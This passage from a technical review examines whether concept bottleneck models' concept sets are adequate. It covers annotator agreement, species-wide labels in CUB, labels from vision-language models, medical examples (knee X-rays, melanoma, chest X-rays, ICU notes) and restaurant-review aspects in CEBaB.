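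High agreement shows that readers share a definition and can apply it to the images at hand. It doesn't show that they are right, since two people can overlook the same faint line. It also doesn't show that the concept matters to the label, which needs a separate test. *Value of CT features* is about predicting gene mutations in lung tumours, and its observers agreed best on pleural retraction, with a kappa of 0.98. That figure would be the same if pleural retraction had no connection with the mutations. Conversely, suspicious nodules had the lowest agreement of the chest X-ray findings, but a developer could hardly drop them from a concept set for lung cancer.

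### One description for every bird of a species

In CUB, a single crowd worker with no expertise in birds supplied each label. Koh and colleagues give the example of a species whose belly some workers called red and others rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow photograph. They also dropped attributes that applied to too few species, which left 112 of the 312. This became the standard version of the dataset. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which also uses it, reports that the vote improves performance but can harm fairness.

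A majority vote across all photographs of a species erases real differences between birds and between pictures. A vote among several people looking at the same photograph would cancel out individual mistakes without erasing those differences. If most males of a species have a red crown, most females have a brown one and males dominate the photographs, the species-wide vote labels every female as having a red crown. It also assigns the species' leg colour to a bird whose legs are hidden by tall grass. In medicine, this would be like recording an irregular border for every melanoma because most melanomas have one.

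*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the species-wide labels with the workers' original labels for each photograph. The two match on about 82 per cent of image-attribute pairs. With 112 attributes and 11,788 images, that leaves roughly 240,000 conflicts. In about 65 per cent of these, the worker saw an attribute that the species-wide label marks as absent, and in the rest the worker did not see an attribute that the label marks as present.

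Workers sometimes make mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a bird's head for which the worker had filled in attributes of the body and tail. But carelessness or doubt doesn't explain most of the mismatch. Workers rated their certainty from 1 to 4, and when Saralajew and colleagues kept only the labels with the top rating, which removed about 45 per cent of them, agreement rose to only 84 per cent.

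Because of the vote, each species has a unique combination of attributes, so the set is sufficient by construction, whatever the photographs show. A model can also score 100 per cent on the concepts without detecting any of them, by identifying the species and outputting its list of attributes. A detector that reproduced each worker's labels would match only about 82 per cent of the species-wide labels, so concept accuracy far above that level on this dataset suggests that the detectors are responding to the species. A person who corrects such a model by looking at the photograph may enter a value that contradicts the labels the model was trained on.

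### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images and text, so a developer can give one a photograph and a phrase and get a concept label at almost no cost. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three of these models with the reference labels of three datasets. CLIP scores how well a phrase matches an image, Grounding DINO searches an image for the region a phrase describes, and LLaVA answers questions about an image. Two of the datasets are Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated scenes with concepts such as "red floor", and CelebA, which contains photographs of famous people.

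The table gives precision first and recall second. Precision is the share of reported concepts that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of concepts in the reference labels that the model reports. Both are averages over the concepts.

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
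| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Surprisingly, the models did best on the plumage of 200 bird species and worst on coloured blocks. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes were too unlike the images the models had learned from. Prior knowledge of the species may also help explain the good results on birds. The study used the 112-attribute version of CUB, which normally comes with species-wide labels, and the question to LLaVA began by naming the class. A model that knows what a species usually looks like could therefore give many correct answers without examining the bird. CLIP had a different kind of help, since Debole and colleagues trained a small classifier for each concept to turn CLIP's image representations into yes/no labels.

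Poor concept labels can easily go unnoticed because they may not reduce the accuracy of the final answer. Models trained on machine labels predicted gender on CelebA at least as well as one trained on the dataset's own labels.

In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether CLIP responds to a concept or to the class that usually has it. They paired a class with a concept strongly linked to it, such as an animal and its tail. Then they drew random sets of images in which the concept was visible, images of the same class in which it was not, and images of another class that lacks the concept. They repeated the draw ten times for each combination and compared the average scores.

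| Average CLIP score for the concept | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (architectural styles) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

CLIP separates the classes clearly but barely distinguishes images that contain a concept from images that don't. Images without the concept had a higher average score than images with it in 40 per cent of comparisons on MonumAI and ImageNet and in 50 per cent on CUB, which is no better than chance. These percentages compare averages over sets of images, so they aren't the share of individual images that CLIP mislabels.

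CLIP thus makes much the same mistake as the majority vote, because it assigns an image the concepts typical of its class. In medicine, a model that did this would report bone spurs because a knee looks generally arthritic. Its label would usually match the radiologist's but be wrong in unusual cases, where a separate reading of the findings would be most useful.

Neither study used medical images, so neither shows how well a model would label a bone spur. The models are also small or old, and Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might do better. But the results suggest that a newer model should be tested without being told the diagnosis, and compared with specialists on patients who have the same diagnosis but different findings. Results for each concept are also more informative than an average. In an experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues with drawings of robots, a language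 model answered about 80 per cent of concept questions correctly but was no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees. A reasonable target is for the model to agree with each specialist about as well as the specialists agree with one another.

Some machine-written concepts have no correct label. Debole and colleagues found that language models had proposed concepts including "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" (a measure of mineral hardness) for recognising birds in photographs.

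### When disagreement reflects real ambiguity

Agreement can be low even when nobody has made a mistake. The workers who chose "red" and "rufous" may have seen the same colour but used the words differently. Merging the two attributes would remove that disagreement with little loss. In other cases, the image doesn't show enough to decide. In the thyroid study, readers agreed more about tiny calcium deposits in larger nodules, perhaps because the deposits are too hard to judge in small ones.

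Using more readers can help distinguish error from ambiguity, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out while truly borderline cases continue to divide readers. The chest X-ray study measured agreement between individual readers and between the consensus labels of groups. For suspicious nodules, W rose from about 0.4 between individuals to almost 0.6 between groups. Some of the disagreement therefore came from differences specific to individual readers, but much of it remained between groups.

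If the ambiguity is real, forcing every label to be yes or no throws away information. Several datasets keep some of that information. CUB includes certainty ratings, and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, marks each finding as positive, negative or uncertain. For LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung scans, four radiologists independently rated features such as margin, lobulation and spiculation, according to *Lung Nodule Classification Using Biomarkers, Volumetric Radiomics, and 3D CNNs*.

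When several radiologists rate each nodule, the concept value can be the share who see spikes. People can check whether three out of four radiologists would call a nodule spiculated, even if there is no correct answer to whether it "really" is. But using the share makes interventions harder, because a single radiologist who looks at the scan and disagrees with a value of 0.75 has only one vote and can't correct it alone.

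Developers often discard the uncertainty that a dataset records. Koh and colleagues used CUB's visibility information when they tested interventions but not when they trained their models. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a model for CheXpert that treats "uncertain" as "absent". The model predicts the label "No Finding", using the other 13 observations as concepts. A scan whose only entry is a possible pneumonia therefore has the same concept values as a clear scan, even though the model's task is to decide whether a scan shows any findings.

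## Medicine: predictions through clinical findings compared with unrestricted models

Researchers most often judge a concept set by training a concept model and an unrestricted model on the same cases and comparing their accuracy. Similar accuracy can suggest that the concepts capture everything that matters, but it doesn't prove it. Medicine suits this test because clinicians already have names for many findings, and because biopsies, patients' own answers and death records can supply labels that don't depend on those names.

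### What a difference in accuracy can mean

A concept model can fall behind for three reasons. Its list may lack something that matters, its detectors may misread findings that are on the list, or its second step may combine correct findings badly. The unrestricted model has a shortfall of its own, because it learns from a limited number of cases and rarely extracts everything an image contains. The measured gap is therefore roughly

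gap = missing concepts + detector errors + poor combination − the unrestricted model's own shortfall

Whether the set is sufficient depends only on how much accuracy is lost because concepts are missing. Suppose that missing concepts lower accuracy by 4 points, detector errors lower it by 3, and the unrestricted model falls 7 points short of what the images would allow. The two models then tie, even though the set is insufficient. Leakage can also close a gap, so equal accuracy is consistent with sufficiency but doesn't prove it. With a sufficient set, detector errors alone could produce a gap of 7 points against a well-trained unrestricted model. A gap therefore points to missing concepts only if it persists as the detectors and the second step improve.

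The concept model sometimes outperforms the unrestricted model. Its detectors work from the image, so their estimates can't contain any information about the patient that isn't in the image. When the concept model does better, the unrestricted model has therefore failed to learn something it could have learned.

Koh and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which this can happen. The concepts are sufficient, all relationships are linear, and each model's excess error is the amount by which it misses the best possible error. With a very large number of training cases, the concept model's excess error divided by the unrestricted model's is at most

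((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of values in the input, and σ_Y² and σ_C² measure the noise in the label and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and ten times as much noise in the label as in the concepts, the ratio is at most (0.01 × 1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Both excess errors shrink as the training set grows, so the concept model's advantage is that it learns faster. With little data, this could make up for a few missing concepts.

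### Knee grades and bird species

Koh and colleagues ran the comparison on knee X-rays and, as a contrast, on bird photographs. The table gives the root mean square error for knees, a typical distance between the predicted and true grades on the study's merged scale from 0 to 3. For birds, it gives the share of photographs that the model assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knee grade: error | Bird species: wrong |
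|---|---|---|
| Concept model, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Concept model, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concept model, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted model | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Unrestricted model that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, all three concept models did at least as well as the unrestricted model. Only the independent model's lead was smaller than the variation between training runs.

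The model in the last row is a fairer comparison because it also learned from the radiologists' findings but did not have to predict the grade from them alone. Its error of 0.425 varied by about 0.010 between runs, so it is hard to distinguish from 0.418. Much of the concept models' lead over the ordinary unrestricted model may therefore come from the extra labels. This fits the theory, as does Koh and colleagues' result that the sequential model performed about as well with about a quarter of the knee data as the unrestricted model did with all of it.

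The knee result is still weak evidence about sufficiency, because radiologists assign the grade by looking for these same findings. Under the study's scoring rule, a bone spur score above zero also implies that the patient had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit.

The bird result shows the opposite problem. The independent model made 6.5 percentage points more errors than the unrestricted one, even though the species-wide labels make the 112 attributes sufficient by construction. The gap must therefore come from the detectors or the second step. The detectors were wrong about only 3.4 per cent of attributes, but with 112 attributes that is almost four wrong values per photograph. Joint training closed most of the gap without adding any attributes.

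### The same X-rays with a different label

Knee pain is a harder test, since no list of X-ray findings defines how much a knee hurts. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Leskovec and colleagues trained a network to estimate pain from X-rays alone. They wanted to know why some groups of patients report more pain than others whose knees have the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grade overlooks.

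The group trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of 1,295 others, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. These add up to the 36,369 observations that Koh and colleagues used from the same source. The label was a pain score from a questionnaire about activities such as fully straightening the knee. During training, the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists had scored.

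The group then measured how much of the racial difference in average pain disappears when patients with equally severe knees are compared. The grade accounts for 9 per cent of the difference, with a margin of error from 3 to 16 per cent. This means that if patients of one race report 10 points more pain overall than patients of another, they still report 9.1 points more when patients with the same grade are compared. When the group used the network's estimate as the measure of severity instead, it accounted for 43 per cent. HealthITAnalytics' *Deep Learning Approach May Reduce Knee Pain Disparities* reports that the grade also accounts for only 16 per cent of the difference in pain by income and 8 per cent of the difference by education.

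The researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from features of the knee that the standard measures miss. If so, a description can be almost perfect for one label and poor for another, even when both labels apply to the same images.

These percentages don't directly test the ten findings, though. The grade is a single number, whereas the findings record where the spurs are and which side of the joint has narrowed, so they may contain some of the information missing from the grade. The percentages also describe differences between groups, not how accurately the network predicts one person's pain. If the network can recognise from an X-ray which group a patient belongs to, it might account for part of the difference without detecting any cause of pain, and the percentages alone can't rule this out.

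An unrestricted model's better predictions also don't show whether the features missing from the list of findings have names. They could be ordinary findings that were left out, such as the cysts that Koh and colleagues had to drop, or patterns that radiologists have never described. A longer list would cover the ordinary findings, but it may not be possible to list the undescribed patterns.

### Skin lesions, where a biopsy decides

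Doctors diagnosing melanoma have long faced the same choice between a fixed list and a freer judgement. They examine suspicious moles with a dermoscope, a magnifier that shows structures below the skin's surface, and can use any of several checklists of what to look for. Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues (2003), in *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, tested these checklists by showing images of 108 lesions to 40 experienced users over the internet. All the lesions had looked doubtful, and surgeons had removed them for laboratory examination, so the true diagnosis did not depend on any checklist.

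The participants applied four methods to the lesions. The ABCD rule covers asymmetry, border, colour and structures. The Menzies method uses colour, symmetry and a set of warning signs. The seven-point checklist assigns points for seven warning signs. The fourth method, pattern analysis, also uses named features, but the doctor weighs them in an overall judgement instead of adding up points.

With pattern analysis, participants recognised 83.7 per cent of melanomas and correctly cleared 83.4 per cent of benign lesions. With the three checklists, they recognised a similar share of melanomas, but the share of benign lesions they cleared was 11.9 to 13.4 percentage points lower, or about 12 to 13 more false alarms per 100 benign lesions.

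The seven-point checklist uses criteria that pattern analysis also uses, so the difference in results may come from how the checklist combines them rather than from something experts see in a mole that no list contains. The checklist also omits signs that a lesion is harmless. For example, participants reported a "starburst" pattern in 7 per cent of readings of benign lesions and only 0.1 per cent of readings of melanomas. People can name that pattern, so a developer could add it to the list. Practice may also have mattered, since 21 of the 40 participants preferred pattern analysis and only three preferred the seven-point checklist.

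Agreement on the individual criteria was a bigger problem. For each sign in the seven-point checklist, the table gives the kappa between participants, the share of readings in which they reported the sign, and an odds ratio. The odds ratio compares the odds of seeing the sign in a melanoma with the odds in a benign lesion, so a value of 1 would mean the sign is uninformative.

| Warning sign | Agreement (kappa) | Reported in melanomas | Reported in benign lesions | Odds ratio |
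|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression structures | 0.46 | 64% | 24% | 5.7 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.45 | 77% | 27% | 9.0 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 0.34 | 75% | 36% | 5.2 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.33 | 49% | 26% | 2.9 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.32 | 55% | 16% | 6.1 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 0.27 | 9% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Irregular blotches | 0.24 | 65% | 31% | 4.0 |

Six of the seven signs are clearly linked to melanoma, but kappa between participants is below 0.5 for all of them. Participants were more consistent with their own earlier judgments, with kappa for these signs ranging from 0.52 to 1.00 when they judged 20 of the lesions again. Experts seem to have fairly stable but different ideas of what an irregular streak is, and better definitions could reduce those differences. Among the Menzies method's criteria, symmetry of pattern had the strongest link to melanoma and a kappa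 of 0.57, so a concept can be both informative and fairly reliable.

Participants agreed more about diagnoses than about most of the features used to make them. With pattern analysis, kappa was 0.55 for the diagnosis and between 0.21 and 0.50 for the features. Disagreements about single features may cancel out when a doctor considers several of them. Or experts may form an impression of the lesion first and then report the features that fit it. In that case the concept labels would already reflect the diagnosis, and a model trained on them could look successful for the wrong reason.

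Derm7pt, a standard melanoma dataset for concept models, takes its seven concepts from this checklist. If two experts would label a streak differently, a streak detector's error may only mean that it learned another expert's definition. A concept model's accuracy on melanoma doesn't show whether its errors come from inconsistent concept labels or an incomplete checklist.

Pooling opinions helped in the 2003 study. Using pattern analysis, the majority diagnosis caught every melanoma, and using the checklists it caught 96.3 per cent. Labels from a panel of experts might therefore be a fairer test of both detectors and checklists than labels from one person.

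### Chest X-rays

A chest X-ray can show signs of many diseases, and the written report usually names both the findings and the suspected cause. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) used 40,083 X-rays and their reports to train models on 11 concepts, such as "mass" and "enlarged heart". The models predict six labels: pneumonia, suspected cancer, heart failure, fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung and "no relevant finding".

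Their main model reasons from diseases to findings. A radiologist drew up a table of which diseases produce which findings, and training then adjusted the strengths of those links. The model calculates the chance of seeing a finding as

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

where r is the chance that the finding appears without any of the listed diseases, and each s is the chance that one of the patient's diseases produces it. Suppose that r is 0.1 for hazy areas in the lung, that pneumonia produces them with a chance of 0.6, and that heart failure does so with a chance of 0.3. A patient with both diseases then has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 75 per cent chance of showing them. To diagnose a new X-ray, the model considers every combination of diseases and weighs how common it is against how well it would explain the findings.

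Rafferty and colleagues compared this model with two other concept models and an unrestricted one. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | Average AUROC over the six labels |
|---|---|
| Concepts, with the radiologist's links | 0.797 |
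| Concepts, with links learned from data alone | 0.763 |
| Concepts, with a decision tree | 0.736 |
| Unrestricted | 0.683 |

The three concept models use the same concepts and the same detectors, which have an average AUROC of 0.80. The 0.06 difference between the best and worst models therefore comes entirely from the second step. A developer who had tried only the decision tree could have blamed the concept set for a weakness that a better second step would remove.

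The unrestricted model's low score suggests that it was a weak baseline. It uses the same type of network as the detectors, and some concepts almost restate a label. For example, the detector for "unremarkable" reached 0.907, and the radiologist linked that concept only to "no relevant finding". The images evidently contain more information about the labels than the unrestricted model extracted.

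Another weakness of the labels is that software extracted both them and the concepts from the same reports, using lists of phrases that a radiologist had drawn up. The comparison therefore tests whether the findings a radiologist mentioned in a report predict the conclusion of that report, not whether they predict that the patient had pneumonia. Rafferty and colleagues also note that a single radiologist designed both the concepts and the table of links.

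*Continual Learning Without Continual Training* (Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether a chest X-ray has a tuberculosis label. The model adapts to new hospitals by using a few stored examples from each, without retraining. During training, it also learned to recognise 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart. Its prediction can use everything in its internal description of the image, not just these findings. When the researchers replaced that description with the model's estimates of the 12 findings, the completeness score was 0.93.

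This score compares the 12 findings only with the model's own internal description, so it is weaker support for them than it looks. The model averaged 0.749 in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the tuberculosis label, so that guessing scores 0.5. If the completeness score uses the same measure, the findings alone reach about 0.73. The most accurate method in the comparison scored 0.814. Measured against that method, the findings' completeness is roughly (0.73 − 0.5) / (0.814 − 0.5), or about 0.74. This is a harsh comparison, because the better method trained on all the data from each hospital, while Narayanan and colleagues' model had only 32 stored images per hospital. But it shows how much a completeness score depends on the model used as the benchmark.

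The 12 estimates also contain errors. Their average AUROC was 0.76 on X-rays from the only hospital dataset that labels the findings. Better detectors might therefore raise the score, though removing any leakage could lower it. There is some evidence of stability across hospitals, since estimates of pleural thickening and lung scarring were higher in patients with the tuberculosis label at all four, even though the share of such patients ranged from 5.5 to 50 per cent.

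Detector quality also varies greatly between concepts. In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 203,602 chest examinations, using 19 concepts listed by clinicians. Its AUROC was 0.992 for pacemakers and 0.936 for fluid in the lungs, but only 0.767 for masses and 0.759 for fractures. A concept model for lung cancer would thus rely on one of the weakest detectors, whose errors could make a good list of concepts look inadequate.

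A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector responds to the finding either. On X-rays from another hospital, Drexel and colleagues' model reached 0.973 for a collapsed lung. But the place in the image where the model responded most strongly matched the region that experts had marked in only 10 per cent of cases. The sample was small, with a margin of error from 0 to 30 per cent. The detector may rely on something that often accompanies a collapsed lung, such as a chest drain.

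### Clinical notes

*ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) tried to predict death in intensive care from the notes available when a patient was admitted. No radiologist or checklist defines this label. A large language model read 1,000 notes and proposed 20 useful questions for each. The researchers merged duplicates and kept the 50 that the model rated highest in total importance. The same model then answered these questions for every patient, writing "N/A" where a note didn't contain the answer. A smaller language model learned to predict death from the answers.

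For comparison, K and colleagues trained the same small models on the full notes. They used equal numbers of patients who died and who survived, with 7,078 cases for training and 2,050 for testing. The table shows AUROC for four of their eight comparisons.

| Small model | 50 answers | Full notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.869 | 0.882 | 0.013 |
| Meditron3-8B | 0.860 | 0.889 | 0.029 |
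| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.815 | 0.856 | 0.041 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.043 |

Predictions from the full notes were better in all eight comparisons, so the 50 answers probably lose some useful information. But the smaller Qwen model's performance dropped three times as much as the larger one's, even though both received identical answers, so part of the drop reflects how well a model can use the answers. Another part may come from the language model that extracted the answers, if it overlooked facts in the notes.

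The 50 questions are also much less restrictive than a normal concept set. Some ask for a single fact, such as the patient's age, while others ask for all the findings of a physical examination. A free-text answer about the examination can contain dozens of concepts, including some that nobody anticipated. A list of 50 yes/no concepts would presumably lose more.

Some of the loss may be desirable, however. K and colleagues warn that notes can mention a patient's race or reveal the outcome in phrases such as "in critical condition". A model that reads the full text can use this information, which a hospital may want to exclude. A concept set that leaves out a predictive but unwanted fact is insufficient in the strict sense, but the hospital may still prefer it, even though the omission counts against it in an accuracy comparison.

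### Detector error and the adequacy of clinical concept sets

Interventions help estimate how much of a model's error comes from its detectors, because correcting a finding leaves the list of findings unchanged. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten estimated knee findings with the radiologists' values, the error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3, so poor estimates of those two findings caused a large part of the error. The concept models and the unrestricted ones differed by at most 0.025, which is less than this reduction. On this task, detector quality therefore affects the error far more than any missing concepts the comparison could reveal.

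Detector errors can make a more complete list of findings perform worse. Koh and colleagues removed eight rare findings, including attrition, a loss of bone that is part of the clinical picture of osteoarthritis. Including them made the predicted grade less accurate. A developer who selected concepts by accuracy alone would discard these findings, even if they were decisive for a few patients.

The case for an adequate concept set is therefore strongest for the knee grade, mostly because of how doctors define it. It may be nearly as strong for the chest X-ray labels that Rafferty and colleagues extracted from reports, for a similar reason. It is less certain for tuberculosis. Twelve findings recover most of one model's predictive performance, but more accurate methods exist, and we can't tell from these numbers whether those methods use findings missing from the list.

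For melanoma, the named features are clearly informative, but the usual checklists raise too many false alarms and experts apply the terms differently. Deaths in intensive care seem partly predictable from 50 broad questions. The loss in performance compared with an unrestricted model is small, and better extraction might reduce it. Knee pain is the clearest failure among these tasks, at least for the standard grade. An unrestricted model detected pain-related information that the grade misses, in the same images for which the grade works well as a label.

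A more direct test would leave out the detectors and check whether adding the image improves predictions of pain that already use the radiologists' own findings. The Osteoarthritis Initiative has X-rays, pain data and radiologists' findings for the same knees. But only one reader scored most of the findings, whereas two scored the grade, so at least some of the X-rays would need a second reading to guard against labelling errors.

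## Sentiment and other text: predictions through named aspects

Labelling reviews takes less training than labelling X-rays, since anyone who can read a review can tell whether the reviewer complains about noise. But sentiment, the opinion expressed in a text, is a hard case for concept sets, because a star rating sums up a whole experience and diners have no fixed rule for how many stars to deduct for rude service.

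Irony is probably the smaller problem. If a diner writes "Lovely, only an hour's wait for the soup", a detector may mistake this for praise, but a person would label the service as negative. The error is in the detector, and the concept set could still be sufficient.

The loss of emphasis and context is more serious. One diner may mention bad service in passing while another complains about it in every sentence. A slow kitchen may ruin a business lunch but hardly matter at a birthday dinner. The ratings probably differ in each case even though the aspect labels are the same, so even perfect detectors would lose some information about the rating.

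### Four aspects of a restaurant visit

The main dataset for studying this is *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022). Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable and used four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each can be positive, negative or, if the text expresses no opinion on it, unknown. They built the dataset mainly to test methods for explaining language models, not to test whether these four concepts are enough.

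Crowdworkers then rewrote the reviews. Each worker received a review and a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or removing it, and had to leave everything else unchanged. Together with the originals, this made 15,089 texts. For each text, five workers labelled the aspects and five gave an overall rating from one to five stars.

Because many texts differ in only one aspect, the dataset shows how much each aspect affects the rating. The table gives the average change in stars.

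| Aspect | Removing a complaint | Adding praise | Sum of the two | Turning a complaint into praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.37 | 1.02 | 2.39 | 1.84 |
| Service | 0.91 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Food affects the rating most. For every aspect except noise, removing a complaint raises the rating clearly more than adding praise does. For every aspect, turning a complaint into praise raises the rating by less than the sum of those two effects. The last two columns would match if each value added or subtracted a fixed number of stars. The columns come from different sets of reviews, so the mismatch is only a hint that an aspect's effect depends on what else the review contains.

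Abraham and colleagues count a label as settled if at least three of the five workers chose it. The majority label matched the editing goal for 99 per cent of the edits, and 88 per cent of the texts had a majority star rating. They don't correct for chance, although five people choosing at random would produce a majority 63 per cent of the time with three options and 29 per cent of the time with the five possible star ratings. Agreement was clearly far better than chance, but less close to unanimous than the percentages suggest.

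Two other restaurant datasets use stricter measures of agreement. In DaSCI's *One Restaurant Corpus*, three annotators labelled 277 sentences from TripAdvisor reviews. Their agreement was 0.73 on which aspect a sentence was about and 0.90 on whether it was positive, neutral or negative, though the two scores use different coefficients. Judging tone may have been unusually easy because every review had either one star or five. For DaSCI's *TripR-2020Large* dataset, three experienced researchers labelled 2,522 sentences, with an agreement of 0.66. Annotators thus agree on restaurant aspects about as well as on the better medical findings, and people may find the tone of a sentence easier to judge than its subject.

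The label in CEBaB is also easier to predict than a diner's own rating, because it comes from people who read only the text and so can't be affected by anything the diner left out of the review. CEBaB keeps the diners' ratings as background information. In one record, for an Italian restaurant, the diner gave two points overall, three for food, two for service and one for ambiance. Predicting the diners' overall scores from the aspects would be a harder test.

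### One review, from text to rating

One of the original reviews reads: "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Three workers labelled the food as negative, one as positive and one as unknown, so the majority label is negative. The service is plainly negative, and the text doesn't mention ambiance or noise. The concept values are therefore

food: negative; service: negative; ambiance: unknown; noise: unknown

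The five readers gave it 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 stars, for a majority rating of 2.

Another review complains of rubbery pasta, a cold second dish and a 45-minute wait. Abraham and colleagues print only its negative food label, but a reader would presumably give it the same four values. The review's ratings were 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the majority rating was 1.

A model that receives only these values must give both reviews the same rating, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Anyone who reads the texts can tell which diner had the worse meal. The values don't distinguish average food from inedible food, because the scale has only "unknown" between positive and negative. Storing the share of workers who chose each label would recover some of that difference, since the workers were divided over the "average" food.

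The same edit also raised the two reviews' ratings by different amounts. When workers rewrote the reviews to be positive about the food, both ratings rose to 3 stars, the first by one star and the second by two.

Other reviews express an opinion without mentioning any aspect. Readers gave five stars to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and three to a text that says only that the place is a hotel restaurant. Read literally, both texts are "unknown" on all four aspects. A fifth concept, "overall opinion", would distinguish them, but it would only restate the label. The One Restaurant Corpus has such a category, "General", which suggests that its designers also found sentences that fit no specific aspect.

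These examples show that information can be lost, but not how often. In 176 cases, two workers independently made the same edit to the same review. Abraham and colleagues found that, in most of these cases, the majority ratings of the two edited reviews differed by at most one star. Differences in wording therefore rarely change the rating by much, but a one-star difference is enough to make a five-way prediction wrong.

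### How well the four aspects predict the rating

Abraham and colleagues report a completeness score above 0.9 for the four aspects in each language model they tested. But they took the concept values for this score from inside the language model, not from the workers' labels. For each aspect, they looked for a direction that separates texts expressing an opinion on it, whether positive or negative, from texts that don't. They then used a text's positions along the four directions to recover the model's prediction.

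Whether a review gives an opinion on the food is a weak predictor of its rating, because praise and complaints are almost equally common (5,726 and 5,526 texts). If four such numbers recover most of the model's accuracy, they almost certainly contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, probably including the review's overall tone. The high score is therefore better evidence of leakage than of a sufficient concept set.

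Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) make a more direct comparison in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*. They inserted a layer with one number per concept into four language models (RoBERTa, BERT, GPT-2 and a simpler LSTM network) and computed the rating as a weighted sum of those numbers. All four models are very small by current standards. The table compares each model's accuracy with and without the layer.

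| Language model | Restaurants, 4 concepts | Unrestricted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 70.98% | 71.36% | 0.38 |
| BERT | 67.27% | 68.75% | 1.48 |
| GPT-2 | 64.04% | 66.69% | 2.65 |
| LSTM | 56.47% | 40.57% | −15.90 |

The layer lowers the performance of the three stronger models by less than three percentage points. The LSTM improves by almost 16 points, presumably because it learns things from the aspect labels that it failed to learn from the ratings alone.

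These models were all trained jointly, so their concept values could adapt to the rating. Tan and colleagues found that joint training gave higher accuracy than independent or sequential training, as it did for the bird photographs. They attribute the gain to concept values that align better with the task labels. This alignment is useful if accuracy is the goal, but it is also how leakage arises. A value of 0.3 for food can mean "average" and 0.05 can mean "inedible", even though the workers' labels make no such distinction.

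But leakage probably isn't the whole explanation. When Tan and colleagues corrected wrong concept values, accuracy improved substantially, so the second step depends on these values to some extent.

CEBaB has the data to test sufficiency directly, by predicting the stars from the workers' own aspect labels and then checking whether adding the text improves the prediction. The two reviews of bad meals suggest that it would, but two reviews are too few to estimate by how much.

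### Longer lists and machine-made labels

Researchers can extend an incomplete list by asking a language model for more concepts. Tan and colleagues gave ChatGPT the existing aspects and asked what else matters in judging a restaurant or a film. They discarded suggestions that reviews rarely mention, such as parking and Wi-Fi. This extended the restaurant list from four concepts to ten, adding cleanliness, price, location, menu variety, waiting time and waiting area. The film list grew from four (acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography) to eight.

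Some of the added aspects seem to come up more often than original ones such as noise. In the combined collection of 8,113 restaurant reviews, 36 per cent have a positive or negative label for location and 34 per cent for menu variety, compared with 14 per cent for noise. If these labels are right, the original four aspects miss subjects that reviewers care about.

However, ChatGPT supplied most of the new labels, and they are not very accurate. On the concepts that people had also labelled, it agreed with them in 69 to 79 per cent of cases for restaurants and 61 to 73 per cent for films. For noise, it agreed in 77.7 per cent of cases, less than the 78.7 per cent it would have scored by always answering "unknown".

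People and machines can apply the same word very differently, as they did with "cinematography". Two students labelled 200 film reviews and marked cinematography as "unknown" in 19 per cent of them. In the full set of 3,200 reviews, most of which ChatGPT labelled, the share is 80 per cent. Either ChatGPT missed many opinions about cinematography, or the students inferred opinions that the reviewers hadn't expressed.

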